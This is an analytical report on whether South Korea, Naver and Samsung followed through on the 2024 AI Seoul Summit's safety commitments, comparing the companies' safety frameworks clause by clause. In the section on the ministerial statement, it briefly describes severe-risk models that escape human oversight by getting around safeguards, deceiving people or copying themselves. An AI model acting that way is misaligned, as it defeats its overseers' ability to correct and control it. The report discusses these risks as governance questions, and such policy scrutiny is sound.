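# South Korea's follow-through on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit

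## What was agreed in Seoul and what it asked of South Korea

The AI Seoul Summit was the second in a series of international meetings on the governance of advanced artificial intelligence. South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted it together on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park. There, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the safety of the most capable AI models, and the participants chose South Korea and then France as the next hosts. The UK Government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* lists three priorities for the second meeting: safety, which carried over from Bletchley, and innovation and inclusivity, which were new. Inclusivity meant sharing AI's benefits fairly.

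*The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a "mini summit" with fewer participants and somewhat less press coverage than Bletchley. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired a video meeting of leaders on 21 May. Ministers met in person in Seoul the next day, chaired by Lee Jong-ho, who headed South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary. The UK Government's official programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), listed one ministerial session on safety and another on "sustainability and resilience", which covered energy use, jobs and misinformation. The Korean foreign ministry ran a separate AI Global Forum at the same site on the second day.

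### Who signed what

Three texts from those two days bear on what South Korea did next. Governments adopted two of them and companies the third.

| Text | Date | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 21 May 2024 | South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Australia, Singapore; the European Union |
| Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | All of the above, plus Chile, Mexico, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, New Zealand, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine |
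| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (companies) | 21 May 2024 | South Korea: Naver, Samsung Electronics. United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI. Canada: Cohere. France: Mistral AI. United Arab Emirates: G42, Technology Innovation Institute. China: Zhipu.ai |
| The same Commitments, later signatories | By 7 February 2025 | United States: Nvidia, Magic. China: MiniMax, 01.ai |

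China signed neither government text. CSIS notes that the hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting, as Britain had done at Bletchley, so China was not at the session where the leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration. Its absence from the Ministerial Statement is more telling, because Chinese representatives attended in person and joined the day's discussions on safety, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*. That release does not list China as a signatory. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* says Chinese representatives signed the statement, but the official list and a same-day report, MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), contradict this. Zhipu.ai, a Chinese developer of language models, did sign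 the company Commitments.

The other four companies joined just before the third summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. On 7 February, MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, found their names in an updated list on the official page for the Commitments, the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The British government was therefore the one that visibly kept the list of signatories up to date.

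Naver, which runs South Korea's leading internet portal, and Samsung Electronics are the only Korean companies among the twenty signatories of the Commitments. The summit's participants list, also published under the title the UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes two other Korean AI developers, LG AI Research and the telecoms company SK Telecom, which did not sign. Fourteen companies backed a separate and more general text on responsible AI, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024). Assessing whether Korean industry took up the Seoul promises therefore means examining Naver and Samsung, and also considering the companies that attended but did not sign.

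### The eight Commitments

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, traces the Commitments to documents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted for their own use, usually called safety frameworks. A safety framework describes how a company assesses severe risks from its models, what risk thresholds it sets, and what it will do when a model reaches one. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to the scientific assessment that governments commissioned at Bletchley, gives two common elements of these frameworks: dangerous capabilities defined in advance, which trigger extra protections once a model has them, and a set of responses that ranges from restricting access to pausing development.

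In Seoul, the sixteen companies promised to publish such a framework by the Paris summit, a little under nine months later. This promise appears in the opening paragraph, before the numbered clauses. It is the only part of the Commitments that an outsider can verify without the company's help, by checking whether the document exists. The numbered clauses set out what each company should do and, by extension, what its framework should cover. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI governance documents.

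Under Clause I, companies are to assess the risks of their models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what a model can do, the setting in which people will use it, and how well the safeguards work. They should also consider the results of outside evaluations by independent testers, their home government, or another body that government thinks suitable. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Naver and Samsung is South Korea.

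Clause II introduces thresholds, on which the rest depends. Companies must "set out thresholds at which severe risks" from a model would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They must also check whether a model has crossed a threshold and monitor how close it is to doing so. A company may base its thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the conditions of use, as long as it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed them. For example, a developer might decide that a model crosses a threshold if it can give real help to an amateur trying to make a biological weapon, and then test whether its next model can do so. Each company should explain how it arrived at its thresholds and give concrete examples of intolerable situations. It should take input from "trusted actors", including home governments, and its thresholds should be consistent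 with any relevant international agreements its home government has joined.

Under Clause III, the company explains how it will keep risk below the threshold, with measures such as changing how the system behaves and protecting the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numerical parameters someone would need to run a stolen copy.

Clause IV contains the strongest promise in the document. Companies are to set out in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and they may continue to develop or deploy it only if they judge that the risk remaining after mitigation is below that threshold. In the extreme case they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". How far this restrains a company depends on who makes the judgments, and the Commitments leave them all to the company, which picks the threshold, tests its own model and decides whether the remaining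 risk is acceptable. Outsiders may give an opinion at each stage but cannot overrule the result.

Under Clause V, companies commit to keep investing in their ability to carry out the first four clauses, and to both contribute to and learn from emerging standards and science. Under Clause VI, each company should set up internal governance to hold itself accountable, keep it under review, and assign named roles and enough resources to carry out the other commitments.

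Under Clause VII, companies will report publicly on how they are implementing Clauses I to VI, except for details that would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share those details with trusted actors, again including home governments "or appointed body". Under Clause VIII, each company will explain how, "if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing its risks and its adherence to its own framework. A company that involves none of these groups can therefore comply by saying so.

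Alongside the clauses, the companies affirmed a list of existing good practices. These include rewarding outsiders who report flaws, guarding against insider threats, providing tools that let users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm they can make it do.

The scope of the Commitments matters a good deal for South Korea. Every mention of a model in the document refers only to frontier AI, which the companies defined as highly capable general-purpose AI that can "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The bar therefore rises each time a leading laboratory releases something better. A company some distance behind the leaders could argue that none of its models qualifies and that it has nothing to assess. That argument would be hard to reconcile with the company's promise to publish a framework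 by a fixed date, but nobody has the job of ruling on it. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, which announced the Commitments on behalf of both hosts, did not indicate which signatories had a frontier model at the time.

The wording is also hedged. "As appropriate" occurs four times in the eight clauses, three of them in sentences that mention governments. A company can comply with the text while rarely or never consulting its home government, if it considers that appropriate.

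The commitments' loose wording has had measurable consequences. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published since Seoul against 65 criteria. They concluded that the promises were often too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do or to check afterwards whether it had kept its word. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that companies set their Clause II thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, so two developers can make quite different decisions about releasing a model and both claim to satisfy similar commitments. Checking whether Naver and Samsung have frameworks is therefore only the easiest part of assessing their compliance.

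### What governments took on

The leaders promised very little about the company Commitments. In the third paragraph of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), they recognised that frontier developers carry a particular responsibility and then "note the Frontier AI Safety Commitments", which in diplomatic drafting means acknowledging that they exist. They used more supportive language for other agreements. They "welcome" the annexed Seoul Statement of Intent on cooperation between AI safety institutes, the public bodies that study and test AI models, and mention "supporting the operationalisation" of the Hiroshima code of conduct, an earlier set of voluntary rules for AI developers from the G7. The Declaration does not call on any government to follow up on what the companies promised.

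Ministers went further the next day in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The relevant passages are paragraphs 1.2 to 1.6 and a closing paragraph, W3.

In paragraph 1.2, ministers recognised three roles for themselves. The first is establishing "frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models that are commercially or publicly available in their jurisdictions. On a plain reading, this covers an American model sold in Seoul as well as a Korean one. The second is an "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations", but only for models developed in their own country that could pose severe risks. The third, shared with companies, academics and civil society, is identifying the thresholds at which risks become severe.

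The next two paragraphs partly define "severe risk", a term the companies had used the day before without defining it. Paragraph 1.3 describes a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. Paragraph 1.4 describes a model able or inclined to escape human oversight, whether by getting around its safeguards, by manipulating and deceiving people, or by copying and adapting itself without human permission. The ministers also wanted more empirical data on highly agentic systems, which carry out long tasks on their own.

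In paragraph 1.5 the ministers called for constructive dialogue with developers and repeated that responsibility for safety lies particularly with them. Paragraph 1.6 says that, through their AI safety institutes or similar bodies, governments "plan to share best practices and evaluation datasets" and to work together on guidelines for safety testing. The ministers added that test methods should take account of cultural and linguistic diversity, which has some practical relevance for South Korea because its companies build models for Korean speakers.

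W3 is the only one of these paragraphs with a date. Ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds for severe risk and to define the capabilities that could produce it, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. In its closing press release, the British government made the stronger claim that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. The text commits ministers only to a plan that aims to produce proposals for consideration.

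In these paragraphs, ministers "recognize", "acknowledge", "affirm" and "plan", and in the preamble they allow for "different domestic capacities", so a government that did none of it would have broken no obligation. But South Korea's own minister had publicly described some of these actions as the country's role, so it is fair to ask what the government did.

South Korea said more than the average signatory. In the hosts' announcement of 21 May, Lee Jong-ho said he expected companies to put effective safety measures in place from design through to use. He predicted that the Commitments would become a best practice across the industry and hoped that companies would build links with "the 'AI Safety Institute'". Opening the ministers' session the next day, he promised "concrete and practical measures", as reported in Asia Business Daily's *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and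 ICT*. When the summit closed, he said South Korea would carry the results of both meetings forward to France. These remarks, made by a politician at an event his ministry was hosting, are not binding, but they show what the Korean government thought, or wanted others to think, it was taking on.

South Korea had little in place to do this with. Just after the summit, the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada pointed out that a draft AI law had failed to pass beforehand, leaving the country without AI safety legislation, and that the planned safety institute was due only by the end of 2024. Because the effort to pass an AI law began before the summit, a law passed afterwards is not automatically a result of it. To judge how much credit the summit deserves, one has to check whether the law's content resembles what companies and ministers agreed in May 2024.

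### What the texts leave out

None of the three documents sets up a way to check whether anyone kept their promises. They create no secretariat and give the hosts no monitoring role. Companies do not have to report to any particular body, and the Commitments set no penalty for a company that breaks them.

The first omission is common to the whole summit series. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo written shortly before Paris, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) observed that successive hosts had organised the meetings without any formal institutional structure. They suggested interim meetings to review progress and a small secretariat whose duties could include tracking commitments between summits. They also saw advantages in informality. Countries had been willing to join partly because the series committed them to so little, and each host could shape its meeting to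 suit its own interests, which drew in presidents and prime ministers. On this account, the lack of formal structure helped the series get so many signatures so quickly. That may well be right, but it leaves follow-through to the goodwill of individual governments. Little had changed eighteen months later. In July 2026 Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, still found informal governance, agendas set by the host and an ad hoc secretariat.

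The text of the Seoul Commitments includes no reporting channel, but the Hiroshima code, which is equally voluntary, has one. According to MLex, on the day the four extra companies joined the Seoul Commitments, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, launched a tool for developers to report on their work under the Hiroshima code. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Google supported the tool. The voluntary nature of the Seoul Commitments therefore doesn't explain why they lack a reporting channel.

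The text gives the two host governments no role in monitoring; their only function is to announce that the companies have agreed. Follow-up before the Paris summit came from one host alone or from outside the two governments. In November 2024 the British AI Safety Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, held a conference at which companies presented progress on their frameworks. Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, cited that event as a checkpoint and urged governments to have companies account for their promises at the summits themselves. No one had taken on the monitoring role more than a year later. After the New Delhi summit of 2026, the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI undertook, in *Building Momentum*, to track what governments and companies had agreed at each of the four summits, including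 Seoul.

The lack of a penalty drew immediate criticism. *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, argued that companies could break such promises without serious repercussions, that the profit motive would push them to do so, and that only binding law would be effective. A reader commented that this was too simple, because a firm that drops a public promise looks untrustworthy to its staff and to regulators, and may face claims that it misled customers or shareholders. The reader added that in many industries voluntary rules have been the first step towards legal ones. Both sides have some evidence. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty signatories had failed to publish their promised framework by November 2025, and the Commitments attached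 no consequence to that. The other twelve had published or announced one, over half of them in 2025, and legislators have since begun to turn the promise into law. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* names the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53 as laws that increasingly require such frameworks.

Several people who welcomed the Commitments on the day expected regulation to follow. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, said in the hosts' announcement that the voluntary promise would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, called it a foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". For Naver and Samsung, the South Korean government was the obvious candidate to add the missing duties and penalties, through its parliament and ministries.

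### Five questions for South Korea

The texts and the Korean minister's comments on them raise five questions about the period after May 2024. The last three have a firmer basis because they are close to what ministers endorsed. The first two rest on the role that the company Commitments allowed home governments and on expectations that Lee himself expressed.

1. Did South Korea check its companies? Clauses I, II and VII allow a home government to evaluate models, advise on thresholds and receive information that the public never sees, though none of them compels it to ask. Because some of that exchange would be confidential, an empty public record here is weaker evidence of inaction than it would be for a law or a budget.
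2. Did it promote the promises at home? This concerns the two signatories, and also Korean developers such as LG AI Research and SK Telecom that attended and did not sign.
3. Did it legislate? Paragraph 1.2 speaks of frameworks for managing risk and does not insist on a statute, but only a statute could add the reporting duties and penalties that the Commitments lack.
4. Did it build the capacity to test? Outside evaluation under paragraph 1.2 and shared testing guidelines under paragraph 1.6 both presuppose people who can examine a frontier model and have access to one.
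5. Did it press the unfinished work abroad? The chief item was the set of threshold proposals that ministers wanted before Paris, which South Korea, as co-host, had more reason than most to pursue.

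## What Naver and Samsung published

Naver published a safety framework on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after it signed the Commitments and almost eight months before the deadline. Samsung announced one in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. Both Korean signatories had promised a framework "focused on severe risks". Naver's first version partly met that promise, but its second version, from July 2026, covers severe risks less fully. Samsung's document barely addresses them.

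### Naver's framework of June 2024

In its *AI Safety Framework*, Naver (2024) set out to manage two risks. The first, "loss of control", means AI causing the "severe disempowerment of the human species", which goes far beyond the effects of today's automation. The second, "misuse", means people using AI to develop biochemical weapons or using a system in ways that go against its intended purpose. Ministers had described two similar kinds of severe risk in Seoul the month before.

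Naver drew up a review schedule for loss of control. It sorted AI into "hyperscale" systems, frontier systems (the most capable that exist or will exist soon) and future systems. It would evaluate frontier systems every three months, or sooner if their capability had risen sixfold. Since no single number measures capability, Naver suggested using training computation as a stand-in, and would review a new model at once if it took six times as much as the last one. A model that improved through better data, with little extra computation, would not trigger the early review, though the quarterly one should still cover it.

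Hyperscale systems get no such review. The English version lists their evaluation cycle as "non-existent", and the table in the Korean version, which Naver (2024) dated the same day, has no entry for them. The Korean version also expresses less concern about loss of control. In it, Naver wrote that this risk does not rise steadily with performance, that some people think it could arise in very advanced systems, and that the company would keep watch because of this public concern. In the English version, Naver wrote that it takes the risk seriously and looks for "signs of alarm".

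For misuse, Naver used a four-cell matrix that classified systems by purpose (general or special) and by need for safety guardrails (low or high).

- General purpose, low need: release the system and monitor it.
- General purpose, high need: hold it back until extra measures have reduced the risk.
- Special purpose, low need: give access only to authorised users.
- Special purpose, high need: "Do not deploy AI systems".

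The English version makes this harder to follow because its example of a special purpose is "biochemical weaponization", which nobody would want to authorise. The Korean text and the English press release Naver put out the same day refer instead to developing biochemical substances, which a drug company might do. The worst cell would then hold something like a chemistry tool too dangerous even for vetted professionals. Naver regarded this cell as mostly hypothetical, writing that such cases may exist "in theory".

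None of this is a threshold in the sense of Clause II. The sixfold rise determines when Naver examines a model, but not what finding would be intolerable. Naver does not define "high" need for guardrails by a test score or by what a model would have to be able to do. Two engineers could place the same model in different cells, and an outsider would have no way to decide between them.

Another weakness of the loss-of-control reviews is that they have no set consequences. The rule against deployment is part of the misuse matrix. If a quarterly review went badly, Naver would have only its general process to follow, in which an internal body called the Future AI Center discusses risks, a working group decides which to pass upwards, and the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. The matrix also bans only deployment, whereas the companies in Seoul had promised that in extreme cases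 they would not develop a model either. Naver wrote nothing about protecting model weights.

It did describe some outside involvement. It named two universities as research partners and described a "red teaming challenge" in April 2024, in which participants tried to provoke harmful output in seven areas, including cyberattacks, discrimination and illegal content. According to the Korean version, government agencies and other AI companies took part. The seven areas did not explicitly include weapons or loss of control.

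The copy now on Naver's website lists the AI Safety Center as its manager. Naver created that office in March 2026, so the company must have reissued the document since then. The rules do not seem to have changed, as the two risks, the review cycle and the matrix match the text that Naver (2024) posted on 7 August 2024.

### Version 2.0

*AI Safety Framework 2.0* (Naver, 2026) is dated 7 July 2026, and Naver presented it the next day at an AI safety forum in Seoul. The new version deals with services instead of models. Naver has been building AI into its search, shopping and other products. It argues that checking the model alone is no longer enough, because the same model can carry different risks in different products.

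Naver's new scheme begins with a taxonomy of nine combinations, pairing three groups to protect (users, other members of society, and the "AI service ecosystem") with three values to protect for each (life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination). A new matrix then sets the level of precaution. It separates a "special domain", where South Korea's AI Basic Act counts a system as "high-impact", from a general domain, and divides the general domain by how widely people will use the service. Naver applies the taxonomy and matrix to individual services through a company-wide consultation process, CHEC 2.0, which runs from planning until after launch.

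| | June 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What Naver assesses | AI systems, with loss-of-control reviews for frontier models | AI services, including those that combine Naver's models with other companies' |
| Risks | Loss of control; misuse, with biochemical weapons as the example | Harm to any of three groups in any of three values |
| Timing | Frontier models every three months or after a sixfold rise in capability; misuse throughout the life cycle | Impact assessment before launch in the riskiest cases, safety evaluations afterwards; no fixed interval |
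| Highest-risk cell | Do not deploy | Assess the impact before launch and keep evaluating after it |
| Intermediate cells | Withhold until safer, or restrict to authorised users | Set safety measures in advance to suit the service |
| Lowest-risk cell | Deploy and monitor | Set safety measures, then respond and improve after launch |
| Working-level body | Future AI Center | AI Safety Center, set up in March 2026 |
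| Final decision | Board or its risk management committee | Board, through its risk management committee |
| Outside networks | AI safety institutes, Frontier Model Forum, UN, OECD | Korea AISI, the Telecommunications Technology Association of Korea, UN Global Compact |

Loss of control is no longer a category. The quarterly review of frontier models and the cell that forbade deployment are also gone, and biochemical weapons are no longer mentioned by name. Traces of the old rules arguably remain. A chemical attack would plainly fall under the life and physical safety of members of society. Naver also writes that it uses evaluation results to "determine whether the service meets our safety standards", which implies that some services could fail. But it does not commit to keeping a failed service off the market, although it had written that kind of rule in 2024.

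Naver states that the new taxonomy builds on the misuse risks of the 2024 framework, but says nothing similar about loss of control. The timing is a little odd, because in the same document Naver describes its move into AI agents, which reason and act on their own within limits that the user sets. Naver promises to look for risks "that need to be newly defined" as these services develop. Ministers in Seoul had specifically said they wanted more evidence on highly agentic systems.

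Version 2.0 is better in other respects. It closes a large gap in the 2024 version by covering products that run on other companies' models. It also places a full-time office, under the chief corporate responsibility officer, between the product teams and the board. Naver commits to consulting independent experts on safety evaluations and publishing regular progress reports. A careful check of a shopping agent may well be more useful to the tens of millions of people who use Naver's services than a quarterly review of whether its AI could disempower humanity, but version 2.0 still does not match what the company signed in Seoul.

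Under the Commitments, as AGORA reproduces them, a company may change its approach but should then provide "transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". Naver publicly gave three reasons: the spread of AI through its services, the shift from products built on one model to those that combine several, and the arrival of the AI Basic Act in January 2026. Its AI safety policy leader, Song Dae-seop, repeated them at the launch, which the Korean business outlet Edaily covered in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026).

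These are good reasons for adding services to the framework, but they don't explain why Naver needed to drop the rules for models. A company can assess every service and still review its most capable model each quarter. The reference to the law does little to explain the change either. Naver used the Act's category of high-impact uses in its matrix but didn't mention the Act's separate safety duties for very large models.

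Naver also did not connect the change to the Commitments. Version 2.0 never mentions them, and neither did the 2024 framework or its press release. Lee reports that Naver unveiled the first framework at the summit, but Naver dates it almost four weeks later. Naver formally satisfied the clause on changes by publishing an update with reasons, but someone who read only the update would not learn what the company had removed.

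Version 2.0 also calls the earlier framework "ASF Beta", a label that was not in its 2024 title and that makes the old rules look more provisional than they did then. It is unclear whether those rules still apply to Naver's models. The version numbers suggest that version 2.0 replaced them, but the 2024 text was reissued under the new office's name, which suggests that someone at Naver still maintains it.

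### Samsung's framework for consumer devices

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is five pages long and covers "on-device AI", which runs on the phone or appliance itself rather than in a data centre. The framework's stated aims are to protect privacy, make products reliable and guard against malicious attacks.

Samsung relies mainly on two processes, record-keeping for data and models, and testing. It checks the quality and privacy of training data before registering it, and keeps "data cards" and "model cards", short standard descriptions of what a dataset contains or how a model performs. It then runs each model through publicly available safety benchmarks for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and general reliability, after which a red team attacks the model in an isolated environment. The testers compare the model with reference models and send interim reports to the developers. If the testers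 find a weakness, they plan a second assessment, and the developers may retrain the model or choose a safer one.

Samsung's account of its product testing is quite specific, in places more so than Naver's, but it does not address severe risks, the subject of the Commitments. Samsung names no such risk, whether chemical and biological weapons or loss of control. It sets no thresholds and describes no circumstances in which it would stop developing a model or decline to release it. The closest it comes is the option of replacing one model with another. Samsung adds on its website that its safety diagnostics look for "dangerous information" among other problems, but it does not say what counts as dangerous or how much would be too much.

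Samsung's framework is undated. On its *AI Ethics* page, Samsung places the announcement in February 2025 and connects it with its attendance at the Paris summit. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, linked to the framework in the March 2025 edition of its survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Samsung therefore published at or very near the deadline, but the record does not show whether it did so before the summit opened.

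No later version of Samsung's framework has turned up, and the company did not announce one when it updated its ethics page on 26 June 2026. Its *Sustainability Report 2026* (Samsung, 2026) describes the same two processes and four supporting components, with small additions such as tools for assessing effects on fundamental rights. The report gives more detail on oversight than the framework does, stating that an AI council under the chief executive and a board committee both supervise the company's AI ethics work. This strengthens Samsung's record on governance but does not narrow the gap on severe risks.

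Samsung also presents the framework, on its ethics page and in its sustainability report, as fulfilling the Seoul AI Business Pledge. Neither mentions the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are the source of the promise of a framework on severe risks. The Business Pledge, in the copy held by "The World and Japan" Database (2024), opens with the companies' role in fostering the AI industry and affirms safety, innovation and inclusivity as values.

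The mix-up may be innocent, since the two texts appeared a day apart and The Korea Times (2024) reported that the Business Pledge "aligns with" the Commitments. Samsung's executive chairman, Lee Jae-yong, had also told the summit that the company would join international efforts on AI. But two years later, Samsung's description of its Seoul promises still left out the demanding one. Its framework looks like a complete success when measured against the Business Pledge alone.

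### The documents against the eight Commitments

The table compares the three documents with the commitments the companies signed. "Partly" can mean anything from an incomplete procedure to a single sentence stating an intention.

| Commitment | Naver, 2024 | Naver, 2026 | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework on severe risks by the Paris summit | Yes | Revised version; severe risks no longer the focus | Published about on time; not about severe risks |
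| I. Assess risks across the life cycle | Partly: reviews of frontier models, misuse checks | Partly: checks on services before and after launch | Partly: benchmarks and red-teaming of on-device models |
| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | No measurable threshold; one example of a dangerous use | No: impact is "high" or "low" | No |
| III. Explain mitigations, including security of weights | Partly: guardrails and restricted access; nothing on weights | Partly: measures to suit each service; nothing on weights | Partly: retraining or replacing a model; nothing on weights |
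| IV. Say what happens at a threshold, including a halt | Partly: a rule against deployment, none against development | No explicit halt | No |
| V. Keep investing and follow new science | Partly: Korean-language safety datasets, university research | Partly: a dedicated office, staff training | Partly: updates to follow laws and regulations |
| VI. Assign roles and internal accountability | Yes | Yes, in more detail | Yes, mostly in other documents |
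| VII. Report publicly on implementation | Partly: method, no evaluation results | Partly: method, and a promise of progress reports | Partly: method, no evaluation results |
| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | Partly: universities, users, a public challenge | Partly: outside experts, Korea AISI | Not in the framework |

All three documents are strongest on Clause VI, which a company can satisfy by describing its own committees, and weakest on Clauses II and IV, which are meant to constrain the company. Between 2024 and 2026, Naver improved on accountability and openness but weakened its provision for a halt, and Samsung's framework has never included such a provision.

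### Does either company build frontier AI?

The Commitments cover only models at least as capable as the best in existence. If a company has no such model, the blanks in the table do not mean it failed to meet the Commitments. Both Naver and Samsung could use this defence, but neither does in these documents.

The argument works fairly well for Samsung. The company builds its own generative AI, and *Summary of datasets used in Samsung's generative AI* (Samsung, 2026) lists public, licensed and synthetic data among its training material. But Samsung does not call any of its models frontier AI in its framework or on its ethics page, and a model that has to run on a phone is unlikely to qualify.

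The dataset summary is not confined to on-device models, so a larger Samsung model running on servers would fall outside the only safety framework the company has published. Samsung also leaves readers to work out the argument for themselves. A paragraph explaining that it had no frontier model, and what it would do before building one, would have helped a lot. Samsung could have followed the example METR has drafted for "pre-frontier" developers. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, already lists Samsung's framework apart from the policies on severe risks.

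Naver's statements about its own model put it in a weaker position. In *NAVER's approach to AI safety*, a blog post of 19 August 2024, Naver (2024) called HyperCLOVA X "a frontier AI model" and, in the same sentence, the world's third hyperscale generative model. Two months earlier, its framework had treated frontier and hyperscale models as separate levels, one with a review every three months and the other with none. Naver also describes the 2024 framework in version 2.0 as a means of managing "the risks of frontier AI models".

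Naver's blog post doesn't establish that HyperCLOVA X met the Commitments' definition of frontier AI. The post doesn't compare the model with the leading American models of the time, and Naver's own definition was looser because it included systems expected over the next few years. Still, Naver can't easily claim the exemption for a period in which it was describing its model as frontier AI.

Whether HyperCLOVA X was a frontier model affects how to interpret Naver's 2026 change. If it was, Naver owed the public real thresholds and has since dropped the only regular review it had promised. If it wasn't, the quarterly review may never have applied to anything Naver built, in which case removing it changed little and Naver could have briefly said so. Neither interpretation explains the removal of the "do not deploy" cell. That cell concerned misuse, which Naver had defined in its 2024 Korean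 text as a risk that exists regardless of how advanced a system is.

The defence also has a problem whichever company uses it, because a model can lose frontier status without becoming less dangerous. A model that can coach an amateur through making a pathogen is just as dangerous after a competitor releases a better one. A developer two years behind the leaders in 2026 could be working with capabilities that counted as frontier when the companies signed in May 2024. The text includes the exemption, and Naver and Samsung are entitled to it if they qualify. But it is a rather weak reason for having no thresholds at all, because a threshold takes little effort to write while a company's models are still well short of it.

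### From documents to practice

Some of the Commitments are promises to publish. If a company's framework has no thresholds, the company has not kept Clause II, however careful it may be in private. Companies also promised to assess their models and hold back dangerous ones, but for those promises, a document shows only what a company has told the public it will do.

There is little evidence of what Naver does in practice, and nearly all of it comes from Naver. In November 2024, The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Meets 'AI Four Kings' Bengio... Strengthening Cooperation for 'Safe AI'* reported that Yoshua Bengio had asked to meet the company because it was applying its safety systems in actual development. This explains Bengio's interest, but it is not an independent inspection of those systems. In an August 2024 post, Naver described regular red-teaming of HyperCLOVA X in 14 areas, but the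 examples it gave, such as hate speech, factual errors and copyright infringement, are everyday product harms. More recently, Lee reported that Naver told the press it had applied CHEC 2.0 from design to launch to AI Tab, a service it unveiled in June 2026.

Naver's quarterly reviews would be the best test of its follow-through. A three-month cycle would have produced eight reviews between June 2024 and July 2026 for any Naver model that counted as frontier. In version 2.0, Naver does not state how many it carried out or what they found, and it gives no example of a model it delayed or withheld. Such facts would naturally belong in its progress reports. Samsung's framework likewise describes how the company runs its benchmarks but contains no scores.

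Naver or Samsung may have internal limits that they consider too sensitive to publish, so their public silence is weak evidence about their internal practices. Clause VII allows them to share such limits with only their home government. If the limits exist, MSIT is one of the few bodies outside the two companies that could know about them.

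## How independent groups rated the Korean companies

Several groups outside South Korea have checked how companies followed through on their Seoul promises, mostly by reading the companies' own publications. Some checked only whether a company had a framework, while others graded the framework's contents, which is a much harder test. Naver passes the first test but does badly on the second. Samsung often doesn't fit neatly into any of the raters' categories.

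### Who counts as having published

METR keeps an index of the frameworks, which other researchers use as a reference list. In December 2025 it sorted the twenty signatories as follows:

- Twelve had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.
- Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.
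- IBM and Samsung were in neither group. METR noted that IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework on severe risks, and that Samsung had published an on-device framework.

METR did not rule on whether Samsung's document met the promise, and other researchers have counted it differently. Stelling and colleagues list the same twelve companies as having fulfilled the commitment to publish and the same six as having failed, but do not mention IBM or Samsung. The 2025 paper on emergency preparedness in China counted eight failures among the twenty companies, so its count must include IBM and Samsung.

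Whether Samsung complied therefore depends on the rule.

| Counting rule | Naver | Samsung | Signatories that pass, of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published a document called a safety framework | Yes | Yes | 13 |
| Published a framework on severe risks | Yes, in 2024 | No | 12, on METR's list |
| Published a framework that covers every clause | No: it has no clear thresholds | No | No agreed count |

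The middle rule is closest to the wording that AGORA reproduces, "focused on severe risks". Under that rule, only one of the two Korean signatories kept the promise to publish.

Samsung could fairly reply that METR applied the rule loosely to others. Cohere is on the list of twelve, yet the risks METR records for its framework are malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code. Cohere also declined to cover AI that acts or copies itself autonomously, saying that research into the danger was still immature. If Cohere's framework counts, the difference between Cohere and Samsung is smaller than it appears from the totals. A strict reader might instead question whether Cohere belongs on the list, but that would not help Samsung.

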